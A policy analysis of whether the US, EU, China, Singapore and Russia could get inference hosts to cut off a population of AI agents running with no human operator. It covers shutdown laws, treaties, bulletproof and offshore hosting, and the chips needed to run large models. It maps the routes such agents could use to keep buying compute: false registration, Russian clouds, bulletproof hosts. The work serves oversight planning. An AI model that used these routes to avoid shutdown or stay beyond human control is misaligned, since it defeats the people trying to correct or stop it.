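The Budapest Convention has 80 parties, including 26 EU members, by the European Commission's count. The United States is a party, but China, Singapore and Russia are not. The preamble to this Council of Europe treaty gives its aims as more effective criminal investigations and the collection of electronic evidence. The treaty also requires members to let investigators remove data, or make it inaccessible, on a computer they have lawfully searched. Investigators could use this power to take down an illegal file, but it is much less suited to an agent's account, where the harm comes from future requests and not from anything stored on the host's machines.

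The United Nations adopted its own convention against cybercrime in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. The convention has articles on search and seizure, interception and mutual legal assistance, and it would create another 24/7 contact network. It is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. In early December 2026 it had three, along with 96 signatures, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026).

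China and Russia have signed the United Nations convention against cybercrime, but the United States has not. Singapore was also missing from the 79 signatories listed in a July copy of the UN treaty record, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. Even if the convention came into force next year, an American request to China or Singapore could not rely on it unless the United States joined too.

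The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American prosecutors obtain some data stored abroad without using the treaty process. With the appropriate warrant or order, they can require a communications or remote computing provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The act also allows agreements with other countries that let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers. The United States has such agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia.

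American investigators could use these powers on OpenRouter, and perhaps on the American companies that sell for Alibaba and Tencent. A router's records might show which hosts an agent had used and how it had paid. The act does not let investigators force a foreign host to close an agent's account, but the records could supply the details needed for an abuse report.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 18 August 2026 and lets a judge or prosecutor in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, and an order to preserve data lasts 60 days at first. Fines can reach 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. A companion directive requires foreign providers that offer covered services in the EU to appoint a representative there. A Singapore host with European customers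 could therefore receive an order without Singapore's involvement.

It is unclear whether the regulation covers inference hosts. Besides communications and domain-name services, it covers services that store or process data for users, but only if storage is a defining part of the service. Z.ai promises its business customers that it does not store their conversations. A host that stores no conversations could argue that the regulation does not apply to it, and would have no conversations to hand over even if it did.

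### When buying tokens is not a crime

States can usually refuse legal assistance unless the conduct is a crime in both countries, a condition called dual criminality. The two legal systems need not use the same name or category for the offence, as a United Nations draft from the cybercrime negotiations states. The legal assistance agreement that the United States and China have had since 2001 allows either side to refuse for lack of dual criminality.

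An agent that earns money by writing software and spends it on tokens may have committed no offence in either country. It is not an offence for an agent to run without anyone controlling it, or for a host to sell inference to an agent whose operator has died. If the agent gave false registration details, it broke its contract with the host, but whether that was also fraud would depend on local law and on what the host lost.

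If the agent pays with stolen money, both countries recognise the theft as a crime, so investigators can open a case against an unknown thief and ask for the account's payment records. But because the offence is the theft, the case gives the foreign authorities little reason to stop later purchases that the agent makes with money it has earned.

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says that what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have been a felony if a human had done it. Offences such as illegal access generally require a person who acted intentionally. If an agent had no human operator, prosecutors might have damage, records and a known account, but nobody who had committed the crime. A cooperative government could still help on the theory that some unknown person was responsible, but an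 unwilling one would have a respectable legal reason to refuse.

The law could instead place a duty on the host. In 2004 the Dutch Multatuli Project posted a famous 1871 text, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then complained that it infringed copyright. Seven removed it, taking between three hours and three days. Providers could be liable for infringing material once they had been told about it, so they had a reason to act before checking the complaint. An inference host that ignores a report about an uncontrolled agent generally faces no comparable liability.

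Some governments want to add this kind of liability to the UN convention through a supplementary protocol. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), China has proposed that providers of technical support and payment services could be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft would cover the criminal use of AI. Western governments have been more cautious. The EU wants any new offences to be narrow and specific to cybercrime, and the UK wants proof of a gap in existing law.

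The Chinese wording might cover an inference host that kept serving agents after a warning. It would still require criminal activity, so it would not help with an agent that bought tokens honestly. The Russian and Chinese drafts also contain broad offences on extremism or false information, which gives Western governments reasons to oppose them that are unrelated to AI hosts. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol.

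### The American shutdown bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a direct power to order a shutdown. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic the month before had relied on export controls. Lieu argues that those controls were a blunt trade instrument with no graduated options for an AI emergency.

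Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop running a model, shut it down, or suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. The order could be issued only after an incident such as a loss of control, which includes a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A company could request reconsideration within 48 hours and then go to a federal appeals court, but the request would not delay the order. Disobeying the order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

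A coordinated cutoff would need the power to suspend accounts, and the bill would apply to hosts as well as developers. It covers a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service and, counting affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices.

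Many hosts of open-weight models would probably fall below the revenue threshold. At Z.ai's June prices, and with the same mix of tokens as before, a host would have to sell about 27 trillion tokens a month to make $500 million a year. Excluding the eight big sellers of closed models, the American hosts in OpenRouter's September directory averaged 3.4 trillion. They also have customers outside OpenRouter, but most would need to sell several times as much to those customers to reach the threshold. Some open-weight models might also miss the $100 million mark. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how developers release their models' parameters. These updates could bring in smaller hosts or cheaper models.

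The bill can cover foreign companies as well as American ones. A large Chinese host could qualify, and so could a small American affiliate of that host if it ran the model itself, because the test counts the whole group's revenue. But the Secretary could investigate abroad only "consistent with applicable law", and a Beijing host with no American assets could ignore an order.

Even within the United States, the plan would depend on companies carrying out the order, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) noted. On 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). If the bill is not law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

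## Whether China and Singapore would order a host to cut agents off

A host in Beijing or Singapore with no American assets could ignore an American shutdown order, but it could not safely ignore one from its own government. It is unclear whether either government would want to issue one. No public case has tested this, so the evidence has to come from each country's laws, officials' statements and conduct in comparable disputes.

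### What Chinese regulators can order

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that finds a user breaking the law with its service must respond, for example by limiting or ending the service. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. Article 22 counts companies that sell through an API as providers, so inference hosts qualify.

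But Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, and it expressly excludes companies that develop or use generative AI without serving that public. A Beijing host that sold tokens only to foreigners would therefore have no obligations under the Measures. DeepSeek and Tencent sell both at home and abroad, so the Measures cover their domestic services, but applying Article 14 to an account in Ohio would require a strained reading. Agents with no operator create a second gap, because Article 22 defines a user as an organisation or an individual, and such an agent is neither. A regulator that needed to act quickly would presumably treat the named account holder as the user.

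The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 is much broader. It covers any network that a company operates in mainland China, so a data centre in Hangzhou falls under it even if every request comes from abroad. Operators must give technical support to the police and state security agencies when those agencies investigate crimes or protect national security. If provincial or national officials find a serious security risk in a network, they can summon the head of the company and require changes. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the top fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and added an article that commits the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening AI regulation. The law does not mention closing a foreign customer's account, but Chinese officials have wide discretion to decide what national security requires.

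Officials also pressure companies without relying on either text. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi four days after the company listed its shares in New York. Beijing can also restrict the founders of a company registered in Singapore. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes an AI agent, re-registered there, and Meta bought it in late 2025 for roughly $2 billion. Beijing disliked the deal, and by April 2026 two of the founders were under an exit ban, according to *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

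| Source of power | What officials can require | Does it reach tokens sold only abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Action against illegal use, records, a report to the authorities | Probably not |
| Cybersecurity Law (as amended) | Technical help for police and security agencies, correction of serious risks | Yes, if the network is in mainland China |
| Pressure on the parent company and its managers | Whatever officials ask for | Yes, wherever the seller is registered |

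The last row matters most for a coordinated cutoff. Beijing could put pressure on the six Singapore hosts in OpenRouter's directory through their parent companies, as well as on the six hosts in China. Together, these twelve hosts carry nearly half of the traffic that matters to agents on open-weight models. No other government could remove so much of the remaining supply after an American cutoff.

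### Chinese worries about losing control

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, lists loss of control among AI's risks, and its 2025 revision made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. Neither document binds hosts. Xi Jinping also said that AI should remain under human control during a visit to Washington in September 2026, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

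A commentary from October comes closer to the case of an agent population. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, calls for China and the United States to agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It also calls for rules on which escapes a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and for consequences if a government fails to do so. State media do not make policy, but Beijing would be unlikely to let a CCTV account demand binding rules on escaped models if it thought the problem was a foreign invention.

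China also has a lot to lose. Its technology companies spent the spring of 2026 teaching the public to install OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and Tencent built a connection to it into WeChat, which has more than a billion monthly users. Gordon reports that local governments were subsidising people who start one-person businesses built on agents, while the authorities in Beijing warned of security holes in agents based on OpenClaw. Uncontrolled agents looking for accounts to steal or machines to hijack would find plenty of both there. Chinese hosts could also lose money directly, since a host paid with a stolen card usually has to refund the payment.

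*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a less worried view from a senior engineer at Zhipu, the Chinese name of Z.ai's parent. The engineer said in July that publishing the weights of today's best Chinese models changes little. Most people, the engineer argued, lack the computing power to run the models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and the United States, which has the computing power, already has stronger models. This argument works for people who have to own their hardware, but it hardly applies to agents that rent from a host, since they can use a large cluster for as long as they can pay.

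### Proposals to restrict open weights

Chinese legal scholars have discussed how far the state should control publication of the models themselves. At a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of ordinary open models would file them with a regulator. The most advanced models would need a security assessment and come under export controls. Technology that bears directly on national security would generally remain unpublished. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of forbidden releases, including any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon.

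China's Commerce Ministry has called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, Cheung and Wang write, citing a Reuters report of 7 July. Officials at the meetings suggested making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. None of this is law, and the officials were concerned about Chinese technology getting out rather than foreign customers misusing it. Still, the ministry could call another meeting to ask the companies to cut off specific accounts.

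The proposed tiers would not affect agents that run on GLM-5.2 or another model already downloaded to thousands of disks. They could make a large difference to later models. If Z.ai kept its next model closed, Beijing could cut agents off from it with a single order, much as Washington cut off Anthropic's customers in June.

Chinese policy has also favoured open models. Ferrari (2026) recounts in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July by urging countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Within days Alibaba, which had kept its largest models closed since late 2025, announced that its next one would have open weights. Alibaba may have been responding more to competition than to the speech, since Moonshot had just announced a larger open model. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judged in *Beyond DeepSeek* that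 state support had helped Chinese open-weight models substantially but might not last.

### What Beijing would give up

The Chinese state has little financial reason to protect the agents' accounts. Chinese-owned hosts handled 172 trillion tokens through OpenRouter in the month to mid-September. At Z.ai's June prices and the token mix from earlier examples, those tokens would have brought in about $260 million, or $3.1 billion over a year. The true figure is probably much lower, because many of the tokens were free or much cheaper. Even the high estimate is only about 0.3 per cent of China's annual trade surplus, which is around a trillion dollars.

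An agent that makes one request a minute would spend about $41,000 a year at those prices, so 2,000 such agents would pay a host about $83 million. MiniMax's revenue in 2025 was $79 million, 70 per cent from abroad, and its adjusted loss was $250 million. A company in that position would be reluctant to investigate such a large customer. The government would have to want the cutoff enough to override the host's interest in the income, and it would have to check that the host had obeyed.

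Chinese officials do have larger hopes for the trade. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, gave the token an official Chinese name in March 2026 and called it the unit of settlement between technology suppliers and buyers. Exporting tokens lets China sell electricity abroad without a power line, because a data centre in China uses the power and sends only text across the border. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, roughly three times what it projects all the world's data centres will need. But China could order hosts to close several thousand accounts and still sell more tokens overall.

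Influence is a stronger consideration. The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization to help developing countries get access to AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to finance projects in poorer countries before anyone else made a better offer. Through the new organization, China is offering models rather than loans. Chinese companies also have a commercial interest in these countries. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai earned more in Southeast Asia than in any other region outside China, according to The Wire China.

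Open models are appealing partly because no foreign power can take them away. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, Chinese scholars whom Cheung and Wang cite, have made this argument, as has the head of a Malaysian AI company interviewed by The Wire China. Washington's June order against Anthropic's models gave Beijing a strong example to support it.

The promise covers the weights but not hosted access to them. Someone who buys tokens from Z.ai depends on it as a Claude customer depends on Anthropic. The Chinese government could order accounts closed and still truthfully say that anyone may download the model, but that might not reassure foreign customers. Alteredverse, a Singapore start-up, tests Qwen models on its own servers but may move them to Alibaba Cloud when its products go on sale. If the Chinese authorities closed another customer's account, a business like that would want to know why, and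 whether they had acted on an American request. The government could limit the damage to foreign customers' confidence by acting quietly, or by announcing that the agents had broken Chinese law.

### Whether Beijing would believe an American warning

Most of the evidence about an agent population might come from American companies and agencies, and Chinese officials have recent reason to doubt it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. According to the resulting report, the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN broke the story in September, and Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells it as background to that month's AI talks. The Pentagon did not comment,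 and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. A Chinese official who remembered the incident would want to see the logs before ordering a host to close an account.

American warnings about Chinese AI can also look like an attempt to hurt a competitor. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models (training their own models on the output of American ones). Cheung and Wang note that by July the debate in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models by country of origin. If American officials announced that dangerous agents were running on Chinese hosts, Beijing could easily see the claim as another such attempt, even if it were true.

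The United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing might reasonably ask why it should help with an American emergency while Washington tries to slow China's AI industry. It has withheld this kind of help before. After the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended cooperation with the United States on criminal legal assistance, drugs and transnational crime. Drug cooperation resumed only after Joe Biden and Xi met in November 2023. China could also penalise a host for obeying Washington directly, under its countermeasures against foreign sanctions, so a host would be much safer acting on an order from Beijing.

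### The US-China incident channel

The US and China have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the idea to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip controls were not on the agenda and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. China's Commerce Ministry later described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

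Within a week both sides had announced the channel. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, also quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI incidents". Both promised another round of talks in or by November. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) listed out-of-control agents among the risks on which the talks were meant to reach a common view, so the agents considered here are at least within the scope of the talks.

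Little progress has been reported since then. In late September, Huxiu described the channel as still a concept. The two sides disagreed about who decides that something is a serious threat to national security, and China had not named anyone to take the calls. On 10 November, Bessent said the countries also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, but warned that their interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

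The Shenzhen summit on 19 November did not settle these points. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of talks as due that month. The two countries have agreed to have a channel, but there is no public sign yet that it works. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

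Even a working channel might not suit this case. Bessent's idea, as EconoTimes summarizes it, is that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. That suits a model's escape from a laboratory, where the government giving the warning knows more than the one receiving it. With agents running on rented GLM-5.2, the model and the host would both be Chinese, but the Americans might be the first to notice the damage. The United States would then be telling China about a Chinese company's customers and asking it to act. Neither side has announced anything that would oblige China to reply, let alone close an account.

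### Whose systems the agents attack

China's record on online fraud is a better guide to its likely behaviour than its statements on AI. From 2023 it pressed officials and armed groups in northern Myanmar to close compounds where gangs ran online scams, many of them aimed at Chinese victims. Police brought tens of thousands of suspects back to China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and tends to be critical of Beijing, argued in 2025 that China had concentrated on gangs that defrauded Chinese people, and that this encouraged other gangs to target Americans. Even by this account, Beijing acted forcefully across a border once enough of its own citizens were losing money.

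If the agents broke into a bank in Shanghai, Chinese regulators would probably order domestic hosts to look for the agents' accounts within days, without waiting for an American request. They could send the same order to every large Chinese host at once, which no American agency can do. The agents would then lose Chinese suppliers as well as Western ones.

If the agents attacked only American companies, China's help would probably come late, if it came at all. Beijing could still decide to help, particularly if the evidence was good and the request was private, because agents that attack American banks this month might attack Chinese ones the next. But it could also ask for something in return, such as looser controls on chip exports, and bargaining takes time. Its security services might also prefer to watch the agents for a while to learn how they worked.

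Chinese officials would have little reason to act against agents that paid their bills and did no visible damage. The Commerce Ministry would be unlikely to pursue an account whose only offence was a false name. The description of hosts that answer to no one willing to act fits China better in this case than in any other, although it would fit most Western governments fairly well too.

### What Singapore could order

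Singapore has its own powers over the hosts registered there. Its Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 lets the authorities direct an online service to restrict an account they suspect of involvement in scams or malicious cyber activity. In September 2025 the police used the act to order Meta to do more against scammers impersonating officials on Facebook, with a fine of up to S$1 million if it failed. But the act is mainly meant to protect people in Singapore. A direction to restrict an account typically stops it from communicating in Singapore or with people there, which would do little about an agent in Ohio attacking a company in Texas.

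The Cybersecurity Act of 2018 may be more useful. It lets a minister direct any person or organisation to take measures against a serious and imminent threat to computers. The threat must endanger a national interest of Singapore's, such as its essential services, economy, national security or foreign relations. A minister could plausibly decide that agents attacking American hospitals through a Singapore company endangered the country's foreign relations. Singapore's mutual assistance law also allows it to help another country obtain evidence without a treaty, provided that country promises to do the same in return.

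Singapore has tended to cooperate when it could present the case as a matter of its own law. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that they accused of running scam compounds. About two weeks later, Singapore police announced that they had seized or frozen more than S$150 million of assets linked to it. Earlier that year, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the final destination of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips subject to American export controls. The government said it had no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but would not let companies use their link with Singapore to deceive others.

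An uncontrolled agent with false registration details might fit that pattern, because the host would be the party deceived. Singapore also has a reputation to protect as a safe place for data centres and finance. In January 2026 its media regulator published voluntary guidance asking companies to keep people accountable for what their AI agents do, which is impossible for a population of agents without an operator. But a quick order against a Chinese-owned host at Washington's request could annoy Beijing, and Singapore works hard to stay on good terms with both. The Singapore government's AI programme has also built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

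If the Singapore authorities did issue an order, they could serve it on a local director, since every company registered there must have at least one director who lives in Singapore. That director could face penalties if the company disobeyed, and the police could also act against the company's bank accounts.

The order would still bind the seller if the servers were in another country, but it would not cover the servers. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have 37 groups of data centres across Southeast Asia, against 30 for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, The Wire China reports, though not all of the Chinese ones can run AI. A Chinese parent that wanted to keep the customers could therefore serve them from Malaysia or Indonesia through another subsidiary, but few parents would do that for a few suspicious accounts. The order would be harder to enforce if Beijing told the parent to refuse. The Singapore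 director could still agree to whatever the police asked for, but the engineers able to carry it out would probably be in China.

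## Russian and offshore hosts

OpenRouter's September directory listed a headquarters for 64 of its 87 hosts. None of the 64 was in Russia or in an offshore company centre such as the Seychelles or the British Virgin Islands, so none of the traffic counted earlier can be identified as coming from hosts in those places. But Russia does have inference hosts, and they sell many of the same Chinese models.

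### What Russian clouds sell

Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), drawing on the business daily Kommersant, gives figures for three Russian clouds. On Yandex's platform, Yandex's own models handled 54 per cent of tokens in the first half of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models 21.2 per cent, DeepSeek's 13.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 7.5. Customers of MWS Cloud, owned by the phone company MTS, used Chinese models 11 times as much in those six months as in all of 2025. They used Qwen most, followed by GLM and Kimi. Cloud.ru, which was part of Sberbank's group until 2022, reported that its total token use had grown 18-fold in under eight months.

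Sberbank, now called Sber, mainly sells its own GigaChat models. Selectel, another large provider, rents out servers with AI chips on which customers can install a model themselves.

Moonshot's main Kimi models have had at least a trillion parameters since July 2025. If MWS Cloud runs them on its own machines rather than forwarding requests to another host, at least one Russian company can already serve a very large model.

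Yandex Cloud charges customers who pay in dollars about $4.10 per million tokens sent to DeepSeek V3.2 and $6.56 per million returned. The agent's round from the earlier examples would cost 22 cents there, compared with eight cents at Z.ai for a newer model. Yandex discounts repeated text, which could bring the round down to about seven cents. Cloud.ru looks cheaper. Its November 2025 price list, *Тарифы на Evolution*, lists GLM-4.6 at 55 roubles per million tokens sent and 220 per million returned, before tax. At about 80 roubles to the dollar, the same round would have cost four cents.

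These are substantial businesses. According to AK&M's *Net profit Cloud.ru in 2025, it increased by 86%* (2026), Cloud.ru earned 41 billion roubles (roughly half a billion dollars) from AI services and infrastructure in 2025, or about six times MiniMax's entire revenue that year. Much of this presumably came from renting whole machines to Russian companies, so the figure is a poor guide to how many tokens a foreign customer could buy.

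### Whether a foreigner can buy

Yandex Cloud sells abroad through Iron Hive, a company in Belgrade, and Direct Cursus Technology in Dubai. Its dollar prices apply to customers who sign with either company, while customers of its Russian company pay in roubles. A foreigner can therefore buy its services without signing with a Russian company. It is less clear which foreigners Yandex accepts and what proof of identity it requires.

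Cloud.ru publishes its prices only in roubles. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, so a card from a foreign bank generally won't work with a Russian seller. Agents without a Russian bank account would probably find it much easier to pay Yandex's foreign companies.

Russian law is also stricter about anonymous customers than the country's reputation suggests. A 2023 law requires hosting companies to join a state register and identify customers before serving them. The law concerns rented computing power for websites and similar systems. It may not extend to inference sold by the token, but a cautious Russian host would still have reason to identify its customers.

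Yandex's foreign companies also expose it to pressure from other governments. The United States or the European Union could ask Serbia or the United Arab Emirates to act against the local company that sells Yandex's services, much as they might ask Singapore to act against Z.ai's seller there. Yandex could respond by moving customers to its Russian company, but they would then have to find a way to pay in roubles.

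The Russian government could order any of these clouds to close an account. It has occasionally acted on American information about cybercrime. In January 2022, Russian security officers arrested members of REvil, a gang that extorted money by locking companies' computers, and said they had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and such cooperation largely ended. Russia would now be likely to give American officials little help unless the agents were also attacking Russians.

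### What chips Russia can get

American export controls have barred sales of advanced AI chips to Russia since 2022, and Nvidia stopped selling there that year. Some chips still arrive through other countries. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August. A server of that type holds eight AI chips, so the shipments may have included nearly 9,000. Russian hosts that buy this way pay extra and can't rely on the manufacturer for repairs.

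Huawei is the other possible source of chips. Moonshot published the weights of its largest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei has announced support for the model on two of its systems, the Atlas A3 and the Ascend 950. A Russian host could in principle run the model without American chips, provided Huawei had machines to spare after supplying China. Beijing would then have the leverage over that host that comes with supplying its chips.

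Yandex's price list includes no Kimi or GLM models. Its newest large addition is DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to Yandex Cloud's *Model Gallery*. Agents that could work with DeepSeek or Qwen would therefore have a better chance of finding a host in Russia than agents that depended on one of the largest models.

### Hosts registered offshore

No documented host of large open-weight models has both its headquarters and its machines in an offshore centre. OpenRouter's directory is weak evidence that none exists, because some entries give no country and a host that wanted to avoid attention would be unlikely to apply for a listing. If such a market exists, it is small or well hidden.

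Registering a company offshore is common but changes little by itself, because the servers stay where they are. Alibaba's listed parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands.

An offshore host that wanted to stay out of legal reach would need to put its machines, as well as its company registration, in a lenient jurisdiction. HavenCo tried this with ordinary servers in 2000.

### HavenCo on Sealand

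Sealand is a Second World War anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, several miles off the English coast. Roy Bates occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent country in 1967. The following year an English court declined to try Bates and his son over shots fired near a British vessel, because the platform was outside the three-mile limit of British waters. Britain extended the limit to twelve miles in 1987, which put Sealand inside British waters, and no state has recognised it as a country.

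HavenCo's founders, most of them American, rented space on the platform and offered to host almost anything there except child sexual abuse images, spam and hacking. The company got heavy press coverage but few customers, and most of those ran gambling sites. Its internet connection was slow and depended on companies ashore. The founders fell out. Ryan Lackey, the founder who had stayed on the platform longest, left in 2002 after disputes with the Bates family, who took over the business. Its website went offline in 2008. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann tells the company's history in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012).

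In Grimmelmann's account, HavenCo offered protection that few customers needed, and Britain never had to raid its platform. A casino that wanted lenient gambling laws could find them in a Caribbean country with recognised courts and a better internet connection. Customers who broke the law at home could still be arrested there, wherever their server was. HavenCo also had no independent court to settle disputes with its landlords, the Bates family, who vetoed a plan to stream films without the studios' permission because they feared trouble with Britain.

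An inference host would depend on its landlord just as much as HavenCo did. A small state could welcome the host one year and expel it the next, perhaps under US pressure, and the host would have trouble moving its chips out. The host would also be short of customers for now, since agents can buy tokens from dozens of ordinary hosts. But a successful coordinated cutoff would remove many of those hosts and create the demand that HavenCo lacked.

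Two of HavenCo's problems matter less here. Inference needs little bandwidth, because a request of 50,000 tokens is only about 200 kilobytes of text. And when an agent has no operator, police have no customer to arrest at home, although authorities could still pursue the host's managers through their homes, bank accounts and travel.

### How bulletproof hosting works

The bulletproof hosting industry has lasted much longer than HavenCo did, partly because its hosts rarely build anything. Their customers, such as operators of phishing pages or networks of hijacked computers, pay more than they would for an ordinary server. The hosts ignore abuse reports, ask few questions about identity, and may warn customers of trouble or move their files to another machine.

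An ordinary host acts on complaints because it wants to keep its other customers, suppliers and reputation. A bulletproof host has few respectable customers to lose. It often operates where the police are slow or uninterested, and it may put several shell companies between its managers and the server, so complaints go to a company with no staff. Some hosts reopen under a new name after governments sanction them.

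A bulletproof host still needs space in a data centre, electricity, internet addresses, a network company to carry its traffic and a way to collect payment. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) examined the records of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that Dutch police shut down in 2018. MaxiDed had become a marketplace for servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, so it could easily replace any one supplier. But its profit margins were very thin, and the paper concluded that a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable.

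Hosts that own their premises are easier to find. CyberBunker kept its servers in a former military bunker in the German town of Traben-Trarbach until hundreds of police officers raided it in September 2019. A court later sent CyberBunker's managers to prison.

An agent population could use this kind of hosting immediately. The agent program, unlike the model, needs very little computing power, so a cheap bulletproof server can run it.

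### From a small model to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A model of 35 billion parameters at half a byte each needs about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of which are active for any one token. It has the same dimensions as Kimi K3, the model it builds on, and Moonshot AI's paper *Kimi K3* explains why only some parameters are active at a time. Much of the model consists of 896 blocks called experts, and each token passes through 16 of them, plus two that every token uses. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different 16. At half a byte each, the parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes.

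The B300, B200 and H200 in this table are Nvidia data-centre chips, from newest to oldest. The set-ups in the last row are for Kimi K3.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the parameters | Enough hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 0.3 GB | Almost any rented server |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 35 billion | About 18 GB | One good gaming graphics card |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | About 744 GB | One server with eight H200s |
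| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | About 1,400 GB | Eight B300s, 16 B200s or 32 H200s |

The B300 and B200 figures come from vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement by the developers of a widely used program for serving models. They write that the model "can barely fit" in a single eight-chip B300 machine. Their installation guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, recommends several machines for production traffic. The H200 figure comes from a set-up published in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*.

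The chip rental company immers.cloud charges $43.52 an hour for eight H200s, according to *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, its page for an earlier Moonshot model. At that rate, 32 H200s would cost $174 an hour, or about $127,000 a month, compared with tens of dollars a month for a basic server.

Older chips also do much less for the money. In Nvidia's tests with long agent sessions, the 32 H200s handled four sessions at a time, while 16 GB300s, from the same generation as the B300, handled 24. On rented H200s, each of the four sessions would cost about $44 an hour. At Z.ai's June prices, an agent making one request a minute costs under $5 an hour, though it uses a smaller model. Nvidia tuned these set-ups for quick replies, so a host could serve more customers if they accepted slower ones. A host that could get only older or smuggled chips would still struggle to match ordinary prices.

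Listing a model is far easier than serving it. *Immers Foundation Models*, the same rental company's catalogue, marked only three of its 19 newest models as available to try online, and the largest of those three had 284 billion parameters. In late July, its *Kimi-K3* page offered neither a shared service nor a suitable server, although the model's parameters had been public for only a day.

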